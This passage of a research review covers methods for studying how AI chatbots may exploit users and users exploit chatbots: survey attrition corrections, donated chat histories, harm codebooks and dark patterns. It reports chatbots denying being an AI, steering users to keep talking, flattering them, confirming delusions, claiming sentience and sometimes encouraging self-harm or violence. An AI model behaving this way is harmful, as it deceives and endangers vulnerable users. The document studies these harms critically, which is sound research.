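Multiplying the two steps (−0.14 × 0.15) gives an estimated effect through human contact of about −0.02. An effect of this size would be about a third of a point on an IQ scale. The estimates for intensity of use and self-disclosure were almost the same.

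The companionship result also depends on the measure used. The figures above rely on a language model's classification of participants' brief descriptions of their relationship with chatbots. The researchers also tested a simpler path, from companionship at baseline through companionship at follow-up to wellbeing. This path was statistically significant with the language model's classification (p = 0.04), but not with participants' own reports of why they used chatbots (p = 0.10).

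### Correcting for people who did not return

The study lost 63 per cent of its participants, though few seem to have refused. About 60 per cent of the original group had left Prolific, where the researchers had recruited them, so roughly nine in ten of those still there took part again. The people who returned had been less happy at the start, used chatbots less intensively and were more often single than those who did not, which makes the raw averages misleading. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 to 4.41 on a 7-point scale, but the first figure covers all 1,182 people and the second only the 439 who returned.

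Researchers can adjust for differences they measured at baseline. The Heckman correction tries to deal with differences they did not measure. It begins with a model that predicts each person's probability of returning from their baseline answers. It then calculates a quantity called the inverse Mills ratio:

λ = φ(z) / Φ(z)

Here Φ(z) is the person's predicted probability of returning, z is the corresponding point on a standard bell curve, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at that point. Someone with a 90 per cent chance of returning has a λ of about 0.2, compared with 1.4 for a 20 per cent chance. A person who returns despite a low predicted probability probably had some unmeasured reason to do so, and λ estimates how strong that reason was. The researchers add λ to the equations that predict engagement, human contact and wellbeing. If the unmeasured reasons for returning also affect those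 outcomes, λ should correct for the resulting bias.

The correction assumes that the unmeasured influences follow a bell curve. To work reliably, it also needs a variable that affects whether people return but doesn't directly affect the outcome. The best candidate here is the number of a participant's earlier Prolific tasks that clients had approved, which strongly predicted returning. But spending all day on paid surveys may itself reduce the time someone spends with other people. People with a high λ, who had been unlikely to return, reported more time with others. This could reflect real selection or a false assumption in the correction, and the data fit both explanations. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the correction cannot eliminate bias from unobserved factors.

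### Which came first

Companionship use, time with other people and wellbeing, the three quantities in the estimated path, all come from the second survey, so their timing gives no reason to think that companionship use came first. A man who became depressed in the spring, stopped seeing his friends and then started talking to a character at night would give the same answers as a man whom the character had drawn away from his friends. As with the breakups in the earlier example, adjusting for the baseline would not distinguish the two men. A move to a new city or a change to night shifts could also increase chatbot use while reducing both contact and wellbeing.

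Another problem is that some of the heavy users may always have been solitary. The equation for time with others adjusts for age, gender, relationship status and how long people had used the app, but not for how much company they had a year earlier, because nobody had asked them.

The researchers checked whether the timing of the engagement measure mattered. They replaced engagement at follow-up with various weighted combinations of baseline and follow-up engagement. The association with wellbeing stayed negative in all of them, but weakened as baseline engagement got more weight. We would expect this weakening if recent use did the harm, or if recent unhappiness led to the use.

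It would be more useful to test whether low wellbeing at baseline predicts more companionship a year later, but the published models leave out that path. Some evidence suggests it matters. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) cites a longitudinal study of adolescents in which mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health.

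The French trial of daily personal conversations is still the best evidence that chatbots displace people. The Character.AI study suggests that something similar may happen over a year of ordinary use, but that the average effect is small.

### Evidence that companions help

Other studies have found that companions reduce loneliness. Zhang and colleagues cite several, including De Freitas and colleagues' *AI companions reduce loneliness* (2026), which they class among the short-term experiments and field studies. They also report that companions can give emotional support and help users feel heard. An experiment that finds less loneliness after a conversation is better evidence about that conversation's effect than a correlation in a yearly survey, but weaker evidence about loneliness months later.

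*Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) suggests why the findings differ. Sahandi and Banks reanalysed survey answers from 467 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom who used AI socially, three-quarters of whom had named a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT as their companion. They used a statistical method to sort people with similar answers into five groups, ranging from those who treated the AI as a useful object to those who had an intimate bond with it. People in the more intimate groups felt much more cared for and connected, but group membership was only weakly related to loneliness.

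An AI companion might make someone feel cared for without making her life much less lonely. It might also relieve her loneliness tonight but make her slightly less likely to call a friend next month. Sahandi and Banks surveyed people only once, so they can't show that the bond produced the feeling of care, and their sample was less likely to include people whom a companion had disappointed. Still, the feeling is a benefit to users, and a study of exploitation that recorded only their losses would be biased.

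### Donated histories

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. In data donation, users export their own chat histories and give them to researchers. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2026) relied on the GDPR, the European Union data protection law that entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. They recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, about half in the United States and half in Germany, Italy, Spain and France. Each donor needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and received $5 for the conversations plus small sums for a survey and other files.

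The resulting dataset, InVivoGPT, contains 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026, with 825,000 turns (a prompt and its reply) in total. The average donor had used ChatGPT for almost two years. Donors wrote most of the messages before the study, so knowing that researchers would read them can't have affected what they wrote in those messages. WildChat, a much larger public collection, comes from a chatbot whose users know it shares their conversations. About 95 per cent of its 2.6 million users had only one conversation, and just 837 met the activity requirements Karnam and colleagues set for their donors.

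GPT-4o labelled the conversations. Donors brought ChatGPT a wider range of subjects over time. The share of conversations about health was a third higher on GPT-4o than on the older GPT-3.5, and the share of role-play was nearly three times as high, while the share about programming was half as large. In May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, around 40 per cent of active donors treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once a month. By mid-2025 nearly 70 per cent did, but companionship made up only 9 per cent of the average donor's turns.

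ChatGPT's language changed more than its users' did. Starting in mid-2024, the share of turns in which it presented itself as a person, for example by saying it was glad, rose from 30 to about 60 per cent. The share in which users treated it as a person stayed between 20 and 30 per cent. The measure is crude, since it counts even the word "I" from ChatGPT or "please" from a user as a sign of this. But the results suggest that the model, rather than its users, made these conversations more personal.

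The researchers also measured steering, which they defined as ChatGPT ending a reply with a question or suggestion that the user then takes up. Over the whole dataset, users followed ChatGPT's lead in 18 per cent of turns and ignored it in 25 per cent. The share of conversations with at least one turn in which the user followed ChatGPT's lead rose from about 11 per cent before GPT-4o to almost 50 per cent later. Such turns were more common in companion conversations than when users wanted expert advice.

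Part of this increase may be labelling error, because false labels add up in longer conversations. A labeller that wrongly marks 5 per cent of turns as steered would find steering in 14 per cent of three-turn conversations and 46 per cent of twelve-turn ones, even if none contained any. Conversations with steering got longer after GPT-4o's release, and the steering labels, which GPT-4o also produced, were only 75 per cent accurate when the researchers checked them against human coders. Karnam and colleagues suggest that steering prolongs conversations, but longer conversations also give a model more chances to steer.

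Not all steering is bad for the user. Someone who asks an AI for help with his taxes and answers its question about where he lives counts as steered. To find exploitation, researchers would have to separate questions that help with the user's task from those that only keep him talking.

The group of active donors also changed over the period because people started using ChatGPT at different times. Those who used it in early 2023 may have been keener programmers than those who started in 2025. Comparing each donor's later chats with their earlier ones would show how much individuals changed.

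### Showing users the chatbot's instructions

Researchers cannot learn from chat logs alone how users would judge a conversation if they knew the chatbot's instructions. Yun and colleagues built a companion chatbot called Day and had 22 adults, mostly in their twenties, talk to it for about a month. Before each session, one language model read the person's chat history and wrote a psychological profile, a list of memories and a set of goals, such as exploring the roots of the person's guilt. A second model used this material to hold the conversation. The researchers also instructed it either to pursue subjects in depth or to get bored and change the subject, and they switched between these strategies on fixed dates.

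Participants knew they would talk to an AI that imitated human behaviour. But the researchers had instructed the AI, Day, to present itself as human, and when one participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, Day denied being an AI.

At the end, each participant had a 40-minute interview in three stages. First they reread their own conversations and marked interesting moments. Then they saw excerpts from other people's conversations, and some began to guess from these how Day worked. Finally the researchers showed them Day's profile of them, its memories, its advice on how to talk to them and its goals.

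Half the participants had felt that Day sometimes had its own agenda, and 12 had acted on its suggestions, such as meditating or visiting a bookshop. After the final stage, all 22 saw its role in the conversations differently. One called Day "the mastermind of our conversation", while another said she didn't need to know how a vacuum cleaner worked to use it. Eleven looked again at moments when Day had seemed to learn from them and often found a fixed strategy instead. Most still felt it had responded to them meaningfully.

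This is a problem for surveys that ask users whether a chatbot manipulates them, because the answers depend partly on how well the chatbot conceals its aims. A company that hid its aims successfully would score well. However, Yun and colleagues recruited a small sample through personal contacts, and nobody profited from Day's goals. The study shows how people reinterpret a conversation, but it doesn't measure exploitation.

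It also shows how users behaved over several weeks, which few studies do. Eleven participants deliberately tested Day, for example by telling it absurd stories. One stopped because "it felt like I was being mean to someone."

### Surveys joined to logs at OpenAI

A company that runs a chatbot can link what users report to what they do. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) did this for users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for spoken conversations. They compared a random sample of these users with "power users", who had been among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

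The researchers wrote 25 classifiers, each a set of instructions to a language model. Five looked for broad themes in a conversation, such as loneliness or possible dependence. The other 20 looked for particular signs, such as the assistant calling the user by a pet name, and ran only if a related broad classifier had flagged the conversation. This saved a lot of computing, but conversations that the broad classifiers missed were not checked further. The study covered more than 3 million conversations, and 4,076 users also answered a short survey shown on ChatGPT's website.

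Emotional signs were more common in power users' conversations, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of them. An average over all users would therefore hide the people most relevant to a study of exploitation. Power users and ordinary users differed much less in their survey answers. Only a minority of each group considered ChatGPT a friend, though the share was slightly higher among power users. As in the trial by Fang and colleagues, very heavy use was associated with more signs of dependence, and users chose how much to talk.

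The way the researchers chose power users makes it harder to tell how their use changed over time. Someone who enters a study on an unusually talkative day will probably talk less the next month even if nothing about her has changed. The survey appeared only on the website, so it missed people who used ChatGPT solely on their phones, and voice mode was at first available only on phones.

### Privacy and linked records

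To find a recurring pattern, researchers have to know which conversations belong to the same person. Linking a person's conversations also creates a record that may reveal their illnesses, debts and quarrels. Removing identifiers and separating the conversations would protect people better, but researchers then couldn't tell whether fifty appeals to loneliness were made to one person or to fifty.

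Phang and colleagues used an automated process to label each conversation and attach the labels to an internal user identifier. The researchers neither read the conversations nor stored them for the study. This protects users from curious employees, but nobody can return to a flagged passage to check its label or apply a better definition to the same material. Outsiders also have to trust a company's findings about its own product. The company could ask some users for permission to let independent coders read their chats and check the labels.

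Karnam and colleagues kept both the links and the text, with the donors' consent. They can correct their labels, but they have promised not to share the data and to delete it within three years of finishing the project, so other researchers cannot check their work. They did not collect the file that contains donors' names and phone numbers, though the conversations may still identify people. They chose an OpenAI model for labelling because OpenAI already had the conversations, and they wanted to avoid disclosing them to another company.

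Fully informed consent is hard to get for such a study. The average InVivoGPT donor handed over about 460 conversations, and few people would reread that many before agreeing. Yun and colleagues warned participants that others might see their chats and told them to talk as if they were in a coffee shop. Eight of the 22 consciously held back to protect their privacy. The researchers did not tell participants in advance about Day's strategies or that other participants would read excerpts, because knowing this would have changed how they behaved. They explained everything afterwards and let people withdraw their data. Donating old chats avoids some of this conflict between informing people and observing their normal behaviour, because they wrote the chats before receiving any warning.

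Donation introduces its own selection bias. People who are ashamed of a romance with a chatbot, or who have spent months tricking an assistant into breaking its rules, may refuse to donate or may delete those conversations first. The requirement of 100 conversations also excludes people who tried ChatGPT, disliked it and stopped using it. Donated histories may therefore understate both exploitation of people by AI systems and exploitation of AI systems by people. The same concern applies to the Taxonomy of Relational Risks, which draws on donated transcripts of conversations with AI companions.

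Donors can consent only for themselves, but they also write about other people. Karnam and colleagues found information about family or friends in 12.8 per cent of turns. If a donor writes about his mother's illness, researchers can read about it without her consent, and she may never know. Removing every mention of friends and relatives would protect them, but it would also remove the best evidence in the chats of whether a user is seeing less of them.

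## Labelling real conversations for harm to users

To study exploitation in chat histories, researchers have to decide what to look for and mark where it occurs. They first choose a unit to label, such as a message or a whole conversation. They then draft a codebook, label a sample by hand, and revise the definitions that cause disagreement. A language model usually labels the rest, and the researchers check its labels against human ones. Each of these choices affects the percentages they report.

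### Messages, conversations or people

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, labelled individual messages in the logs of 19 people who had become caught up in delusions while talking to chatbots. Message labels preserve the order of events, so the researchers could check how chatbots responded to particular messages. After a user declared love for it, a chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within the next three messages.

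Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, instead rated 1.5 million whole conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. Rating a whole conversation can capture a gradual build-up that no single message shows, but the rating doesn't record who started the build-up.

Neither unit is a person, so counting either one doesn't show how many users are affected. Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Suppose every user has 300 conversations a year. If the severe cases fell at random, about 20 per cent of users would have at least one that year. If each affected user had 50, fewer than 0.5 per cent of users would be affected. These two possibilities call for very different responses, but the researchers can't tell which is closer to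 the truth because privacy rules limited them to single conversations.

### Writing the codebook

A codebook can start from the conversations or from theory. Moore and colleagues started from the conversations. Five of them read the three complete logs they had at the time, listed recurring themes, and compared these with the questionnaires clinicians use to assess psychosis. A psychiatrist on the team helped refine the list. In each of three rounds, the researchers and a language model labelled the same messages, and the researchers rewrote definitions where the labels differed. They started with 53 codes and ended with 28.

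Some codes apply to the chatbot, for example when it implies that it is sentient, claims to understand the user as nobody else does, or dismisses evidence against the user's theory. Others apply to the user, for example when they treat the chatbot as a person or write that they feel alone. Each definition comes with examples and a list of things that don't count. A message counts as suicidal only if the user explicitly expresses a present or future wish or plan to harm themselves, which rules out "I died laughing", song lyrics and memories of an earlier crisis. Exclusions like these help coders agree, but they also cause the code to miss people who only hint at wanting to harm themselves.

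Rewriting definitions until a model and human coders agree carries a similar risk. The easiest way to end a disagreement is to narrow the definition to cases the model can recognise, but this excludes subtle cases, which may matter most for detecting exploitation.

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) collected descriptions of unhealthy reliance from psychology, communication research and human-computer interaction research, and turned them into 14 behaviours that a reader could identify in a transcript. Starting from theory ties the labels to concepts that other researchers use, but it may miss behaviour that nobody has described yet.

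Sharma and colleagues cite a forerunner of both codebooks by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the Character.AI survey. That study sorted harmful behaviour by the companion chatbot Replika into six classes, using conversation excerpts that users had posted on Reddit. People post excerpts they find funny, touching or alarming, so this material can show what kinds of harm occur but not how often.

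### Risk and harm in conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. In their example, someone asks an AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear a forest. She knows the facts and cares about the forest, but if the draft misstates her position and she submits it, her action does not fit her values.

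A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so the researchers mostly rated disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will disempower the user. They compare this to a patient's dependence on a doctor for information and prescriptions, which creates a potential for disempowerment however well the doctor behaves. The possible ratings are none, mild, moderate and severe.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Severe |
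|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI leaves a mistaken statistic uncorrected | The AI confirms a delusion or supplies invented information |
| Value judgments | The user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI |
| Actions | The user asks whether to send a message but keeps the decision | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

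The severe rating for beliefs depends on what the AI writes, while the other two severe ratings depend mainly on how much the user delegates. A conversation could therefore get either of those two ratings even if the AI never encouraged the user to delegate.

The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors", which they didn't count as disempowerment but expected to make it more likely: treating the AI as an authority, being emotionally attached to it, depending on it in daily life, and being vulnerable, for example because of a mental health crisis.

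The conversations came from one week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first discarded those that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical work, leaving about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated these on all seven scales. In a separate test, Haiku discarded about 12 per cent of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale, so this filtering makes the final rates somewhat too low.

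For each of the three kinds of disempowerment potential, Opus rated between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations as severe. Severe vulnerability was more common, at about one in 300. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up around 40 per cent of all use. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at Claude's rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, but they expect rates to vary a good deal between products.

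The check on these ratings was limited to one person, who rated 50 conversations on the seven scales. This gave 350 ratings to compare with those from Opus. The two sets matched exactly in 74 per cent of cases and were within one level in 96 per cent. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that rated every conversation "mild" on every scale would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

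Fifty conversations are also too few to test a label this rare. Opus labelled about 1,140 of the 110,000 conversations as a severe risk to beliefs. If it had applied that label wrongly to 0.5 per cent of the 110,000, about 550 of the 1,140, or nearly half, would be mistakes. Ruling out an error rate that high with reasonable confidence would require checking about 600 harmless conversations from the same pool and finding no mistakes. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

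The researchers also looked for actual harm, which they call actualised disempowerment. The signs were regret about something the user had done on the AI's advice, or actions based on a false belief that the AI had supported. Opus found distorted beliefs of this kind in 0.048 per cent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, but no distorted value judgments. The researchers think these figures are probably lower bounds, since few people return to tell a chatbot that its advice harmed them. This assumes that few of the labels are false alarms, which the researchers could test on only a handful of real cases.

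To learn what the flagged conversations contained without reading them, the researchers had Opus summarise each one. Software then grouped similar summaries, and a language model described each group without quoting anyone at length. When Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, it usually did so by endorsing what the user already thought, and seldom by inventing facts. In one group, users described being watched or stalked, Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED", and the users built larger conspiracies on its answers. Most conversations that risked distorting beliefs escalated in this way. Conversations about values or actions tended not to escalate, but users kept returning for a verdict on a partner or the wording of their next text message. Some users sent messages Claude had written and said afterwards, "it wasn't me". The researchers found that the group descriptions did not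 always represent the conversations accurately.

Conversations with higher ratings on the amplifying factors generally had more disempowerment potential and more signs of actual harm. The researchers had predicted this, but the same model, Opus, had rated everything from the same text. If a desperate tone led Opus to give higher ratings on every scale, the ratings would rise together even if the things they measure were unrelated.

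### Why the rates rose

Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations fairly soon but keeps them longer if users have marked them with a thumbs up or down. Sharma and colleagues applied their ratings to more than 500,000 of these marked conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent.

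The sharp rise came shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, so the new models may have contributed to it. But the increase built up over several months, and we would expect a sudden jump if the models alone had caused it. Users also brought more personal subjects to Claude over the year, but this explains at most part of the rise, because the rates went up within the riskiest subjects too.

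People may also have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles, and the kind of person who rates conversations may have changed. Suppose that 1,000 conversations receive ratings in a month, of which 50 carry a risk and 400 are complaints about wrong answers. If a better model prevents 300 of those complaints, the risky share rises from 5 to about 7 per cent with no increase in risky conversations. Sharma and colleagues think that several of these causes probably operated together, but their data cannot separate them. Sending the same opening messages to the old and new models would at least isolate the models' contribution.

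### Nineteen people caught up in delusions

Moore and colleagues recruited some participants through a survey and others through the Human Line Project, an organisation for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. Some had already told their stories to journalists. One participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. The 19 logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The model was usually GPT-4o where the researchers could identify it.

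There were too many messages to label by hand, so the researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Flash read each one with the three messages before it and score it from 0 to 10 on every code. They applied most codes at a score of 7 or higher, but required a 9 for the codes about self-harm and violence and for a few others. A higher cut-off produces fewer false alarms but misses more real cases.

To check the labels, the researchers took 20 messages for each code, ten that Gemini had flagged and ten chosen at random. Three of the researchers labelled each message without seeing Gemini's answer. Agreement among the three, measured by a version of kappa for more than two coders, was 0.613. Gemini's agreement with the majority was 0.566, which suggests it was nearly as good as another human coder.

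That figure overstates Gemini's performance, because half of the messages were ones it had flagged. On the random messages alone, its kappa was 0.448, and it applied a code 49 times, while the human majority did so 25 times. If that ratio held throughout the logs, the codes would on average be about half as common as in Gemini's labels. The quality of the labels also varied greatly between codes, as a selection shows.

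| Code | Kappa, Gemini and people | Kappa among people |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot implies that it is sentient | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| The chatbot expresses romantic interest | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| The user expresses suicidal thoughts | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| The chatbot attributes grand significance to the user or their ideas | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| The chatbot stresses its friendship with the user | 0.03 | 0.11 |

Each row is based on only 20 messages, so the exact values mean little, but they help show which results to trust. Gemini labelled 21.2 per cent of the chatbot's messages as implying that it was sentient, and human coders confirmed 13 of the 14 such labels in the test. It labelled 37.5 per cent as attributing grand significance to the user, but the coders confirmed only 4 of 13 of those labels and hardly agreed with each other on this code.

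The paper's headline claim that sycophancy is pervasive in these conversations needs similar care. The paper reports that over 70 per cent of the chatbot's messages were sycophantic in one place and over 80 per cent in another. One of the most common codes in this category is for replies that restate what the user has just said, which good listeners often do.

Because mistakes about suicide and violence are serious, two of the researchers read every user message that Gemini had flagged for either. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts. This removed the false alarms but couldn't recover messages that Gemini had missed. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 per cent of the suicidal cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10 per cent. The 10 per cent figure may be too high,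 because human coders checked 10 replies that Gemini had labelled as facilitating self-harm and confirmed only 3. The paper reports that the chatbot encouraged violence in 33 per cent of the violent cases in one passage and 17 per cent in another.

The result closest to exploitation concerns the length of conversations. For each message, the researchers predicted how much of the conversation was still to come:

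log(messages remaining) = a + b × (code present) + c × (relative position of the message)

Here b measures how much longer the rest of the conversation is when a code is present. A b of 0.7 would mean about twice as long, because e^0.7 is about 2. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. They continued for over 50 per cent longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient.

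Moore and colleagues found that romance and claims of sentience are more common in long conversations. A company that wanted more engagement could find this useful, but the calculation does not show that romance keeps people talking. It compares messages at the same relative position, so it mostly compares long conversations with short ones. A message halfway through a conversation of 1,000 messages has 500 to come, while one halfway through a conversation of 100 has 50. People may talk for longer because the chatbot says it loves them, or the subject may come up because they have already talked for hours. They present the result as a correlation and call for studies that could establish causes.

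### Reliance and harm as separate labels

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish overreliance from ordinary emotional reliance by qualities such as compulsion rather than by amount, because nobody can say how much comfort from an AI is too much. Signs of overreliance include trouble ending a conversation and leaving important judgments to the AI.

The Taxonomy of Relational Risks has separate labels for relational harm, which covers damage to a user's state of mind, to a particular relationship, or to their social life as a whole. If a codebook treated dependence as harm, every dependent user would count as harmed, and nobody could use the labels to find out whether dependence leads to harm. Some users are also harmed without depending on the AI, for example if a companion they talk to only occasionally is cruel to them.

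Five annotators applied the taxonomy to 114 transcripts from 110 users of Character.AI and Replika. At least one behaviour related to overreliance appeared in 72 transcripts (63.2 per cent), and relational harm appeared in 12 (10.5 per cent). A single message was enough for a transcript to count towards the first figure, and only 9.8 per cent of users' messages showed any of the behaviours.

Most of the transcripts probably also cover too little time to show a habit. Among the 63 donors whose files had usable timestamps, the median history spanned 0.1 days, or about two and a half hours, though a few very long histories raised the average to 92 days. These figures include some donors whose transcripts the researchers later excluded. An annotator reading an afternoon's chat can see someone ask for reassurance four times, but not whether she does so every week. Harm is probably even harder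 to detect in short histories than overreliance, because losing touch with friends takes months and appears in the transcript only if the user mentions it. The gap between 63.2 and 10.5 per cent is therefore weak evidence that overreliance is usually harmless.

Before labelling, the researchers removed 41 transcripts that consisted only of role-play, since we can learn little about a writer from a character's despair. Excluding stories is sensible for most users, but it would miss the beginning of some cases. One of Moore and colleagues' participants began by writing fiction with a chatbot and ended up believing that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters.

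### The user's state and the chatbot's reply

"You're right" is a harmless answer to someone complaining about the weather and a dangerous one to a man who thinks his neighbours are poisoning him. To capture this difference, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, label both sides of each exchange. The user's message gets one of five labels: distress with an external cause, internal distress, a request for help, the expression of a significant belief, or no vulnerability. The reply gets one of seven:

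- setting a boundary, pushing back or referring the user to outside help
- expressing care
- giving practical support
- asking a follow-up question
- validating the user's feelings
- agreeing with a belief
- anything else

A coder can then distinguish agreement that follows a significant belief, which may be sycophantic, from agreement about the weather.

Two of the authors developed these categories over ten rounds of 100 messages each. Gemini then labelled about 47,000 messages, handling the users' and the chatbots' in separate passes so that its labels for one side would not influence those for the other. Its kappa with the two authors was 0.70 and 0.59, compared with 0.66 between the authors. However, it missed about two-thirds of the replies that set boundaries, pushed back or made referrals, so a platform may challenge its users more often than the labels show.

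The messages came from 145 transcripts donated by users of Character.AI and Replika, and 386 from an experiment in which 110 people talked once a week for four weeks to a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1 and remembered earlier sessions. Some of the donated transcripts may also appear in Nguyen and colleagues' study, since the two papers share a co-author and both use transcripts donated by users of the same two apps.

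Chu and colleagues used the labels to estimate each platform's response policy, meaning the probability of each kind of reply given the user's state. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would best explain a series of choices. These rewards summarise how a chatbot behaves, not what its developer trained it to maximise, so they are not evidence that a company meant to exploit anyone.

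When users expressed internal distress, GPT-4.1 offered practical support more often than the companion apps, by 25 percentage points over Character.AI and 30 over Replika. Replika asked questions more often. These differences partly reflect the platforms' different users and the fact that people on Character.AI talk to characters written by other users.

Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions, a change that a study of single replies could not have found. Chu and colleagues see this as a loss of the friction that might make someone reconsider. But a chatbot that remembers last week's conversation also has less need to ask. Coders could test this explanation by separating questions that gather facts from questions that invite the user to reconsider.

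### Who should do the labelling

Clinicians can recognise a delusion that a layperson might mistake for an eccentric hobby. But experts still disagree, as the low kappas among Moore and colleagues' coders show, and they can't tell from a transcript whether a decision fits values the user never stated.

Language models can label conversations cheaply and without any person having to read them. Their mistakes are harder to notice, however, because a model can make the same mistake thousands of times. Another problem is that a Claude model judged Claude's conversations on behalf of the company that sells it. The model might, for example, overlook faults in a style of reply that it would have produced itself. Chu and colleagues had a Claude model relabel a fifth of their data. It agreed with Gemini's labels on 86.5 per cent of user states and 75.6 per cent of replies, and the main results held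 under both sets of labels. This kind of check can expose the quirks of one model, but not errors that both models share.

Users know better than anyone what they value and what happened after they closed the app, but they are less good at noticing manipulation. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one. They built the scenarios around what they call LLM dark patterns, meaning manipulative or deceptive strategies, whether designed or accidental, that steer users towards beliefs, decisions or behaviour they might not otherwise adopt.

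Participants readily noticed replies that claimed false authority, intruded on their privacy or seemed intended to sell them something. They often missed flattery, excessive politeness and long-windedness, or accepted them as the way chatbots normally talk. People who were concentrating on a task, or who trusted the AI's judgment more than their own, were especially likely to miss them. A minority accepted or even preferred some of the manipulative replies they noticed, because they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining. When asked who was responsible, some participants blamed the companies, while others blamed the model or the users.

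The participants in this study had been asked to compare replies, which probably made them more alert than they would be during a conversation. The problem is worse when the harm is a false belief. Most of the users whom Sharma and colleagues classed as having adopted distorted beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation, and would presumably have labelled the conversation as helpful. Users also rated conversations with disempowerment potential higher than average.

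It would make sense for trained coders or models to label what the chatbot did, and for users to report some weeks later what they had done as a result and whether they regretted it. Shi and colleagues treat noticing a tactic and judging it as separate questions, and a labelling scheme could do the same. If a user enjoys flattery that a coder has marked as manipulative, both labels may be correct, and averaging them would hide the disagreement.

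### Ordinary users and harmed users

Sharma and colleagues drew a random sample of conversations, so they can estimate how common a pattern is on Claude and in which subjects it occurs. They know almost nothing about what happened to the users afterwards. Moore and colleagues know that their participants came to harm, and could follow some of them through hundreds of conversations. But they deliberately left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so the fact that all 19 participants had delusions can't be used to estimate how common delusions are.

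A sample of harmed users also cannot show which features of a conversation are dangerous. In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot implied that it had feelings or was sentient. Researchers could test whether such claims are linked to harm by applying the same codebook to the logs of equally heavy users who came to no harm, and measuring how much rarer the claims are there, if at all.

Even with a comparison group, estimating the size of the risk requires the base rate of harm, which only a sample of ordinary users can supply. Suppose the chatbot claims to be sentient in the logs of 95 per cent of harmed users and 50 per cent of unharmed ones, and that one heavy user in 10,000 comes to harm. The risk would then be about 1.9 in 10,000 for users who see such claims and 0.1 in 10,000 for those who don't. The relative difference is large, but nearly everyone who saw the claims would still be unharmed.

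The companion transcripts fall between these extremes. Nguyen and colleagues' data came from an original survey of 303 people, 167 of whom agreed to donate their conversations. Harm wasn't their reason for volunteering, but they weren't a random sample of companion users either.

### Labels for harm and labels for gain

These codebooks describe what happens to users much better than they describe who benefits. This is partly because the researchers who wrote them were worried about delusion, dependence and loss of autonomy, which all affect the user. They also had only the transcripts, and most evidence of who gains is found elsewhere. A coder who sees a chatbot beg someone to stay can reasonably suspect that the company gains, but under a flat monthly fee, a customer who talks all night may cost the company more in computing than he pays.

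The term "dark pattern" comes closer to exploitation. In website and app design, it usually means a deliberate choice that benefits the provider at the user's expense. Shi and colleagues dropped the requirement of intent, because it is hard to tell whether a model's behaviour is deliberate, and focused on the effect on users. This makes the concept easier to apply to conversations, but it also lets a coder record that a reply steered someone without establishing that anybody gained. Companies could look for such gains by linking labels to payments, cancellations and time spent, much as OpenAI linked survey answers to its logs.

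These labels hardly cover how users treat the AI. Moore and colleagues' code for violent thoughts excludes violence directed at the chatbot. The first filter in Sharma and colleagues' study removed users with malicious intent, because an AI should not empower them, and so discarded many of the people most likely to exploit it. Some mistreatment was included by accident. Among 539 conversations that Opus had flagged because the user seemed to treat the AI as a superior, the second most common arrangement reversed these roles, with users making Claude call them "Master" or act as a servant. The researchers attributed this to the limits of their classifier and noted that it might bear on the welfare of AI systems.

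## Evidence that people exploit AI systems

The best evidence on whether people exploit AI systems comes from economic games, where exploitation means defecting against a partner one expects to cooperate. Codebooks for real conversations mostly leave out what users do to the AI. Researchers who study chat logs have counted insults, threats and attempts to make a model break its rules, but these only partly overlap with exploitation.

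### Defecting against a cooperative machine

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) used the following payoffs in *Algorithm exploitation*, with each point worth two US cents.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 70 points each | Player 0, partner 100 |
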